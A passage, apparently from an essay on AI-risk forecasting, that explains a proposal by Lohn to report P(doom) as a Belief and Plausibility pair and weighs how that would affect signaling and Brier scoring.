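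Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility. Belief measures how much the evidence supports an outcome, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it:

$$\text{Plausibility}(A) = 1 - \text{Belief}(\text{not } A).$$

The gap between them, here 1/2, measures ignorance. Once you have seen all six sides, the gap disappears and both numbers equal the probability.

Two experts who both say that their P(doom) is 10 percent could give different answers under this system. One might report a Belief of 8 percent and a Plausibility of 12 percent, meaning that the evidence nearly settles the matter. The other might report 1 percent and 70 percent, meaning that there is little evidence that a catastrophe will happen and not much that it won't. Research would be far more valuable in the second case, because there is more left to learn. Lohn suggests that policymakers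 also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

The proposal would make it harder to present a guess as a measurement, but it wouldn't prevent signaling. A campaigner could emphasize the 70 percent and a company the 1 percent, and a headline would probably include only one of them. The Brier score is also calculated from a single probability, so scoring a pair of numbers like this would require a rule for combining them, even for events that people can eventually check.
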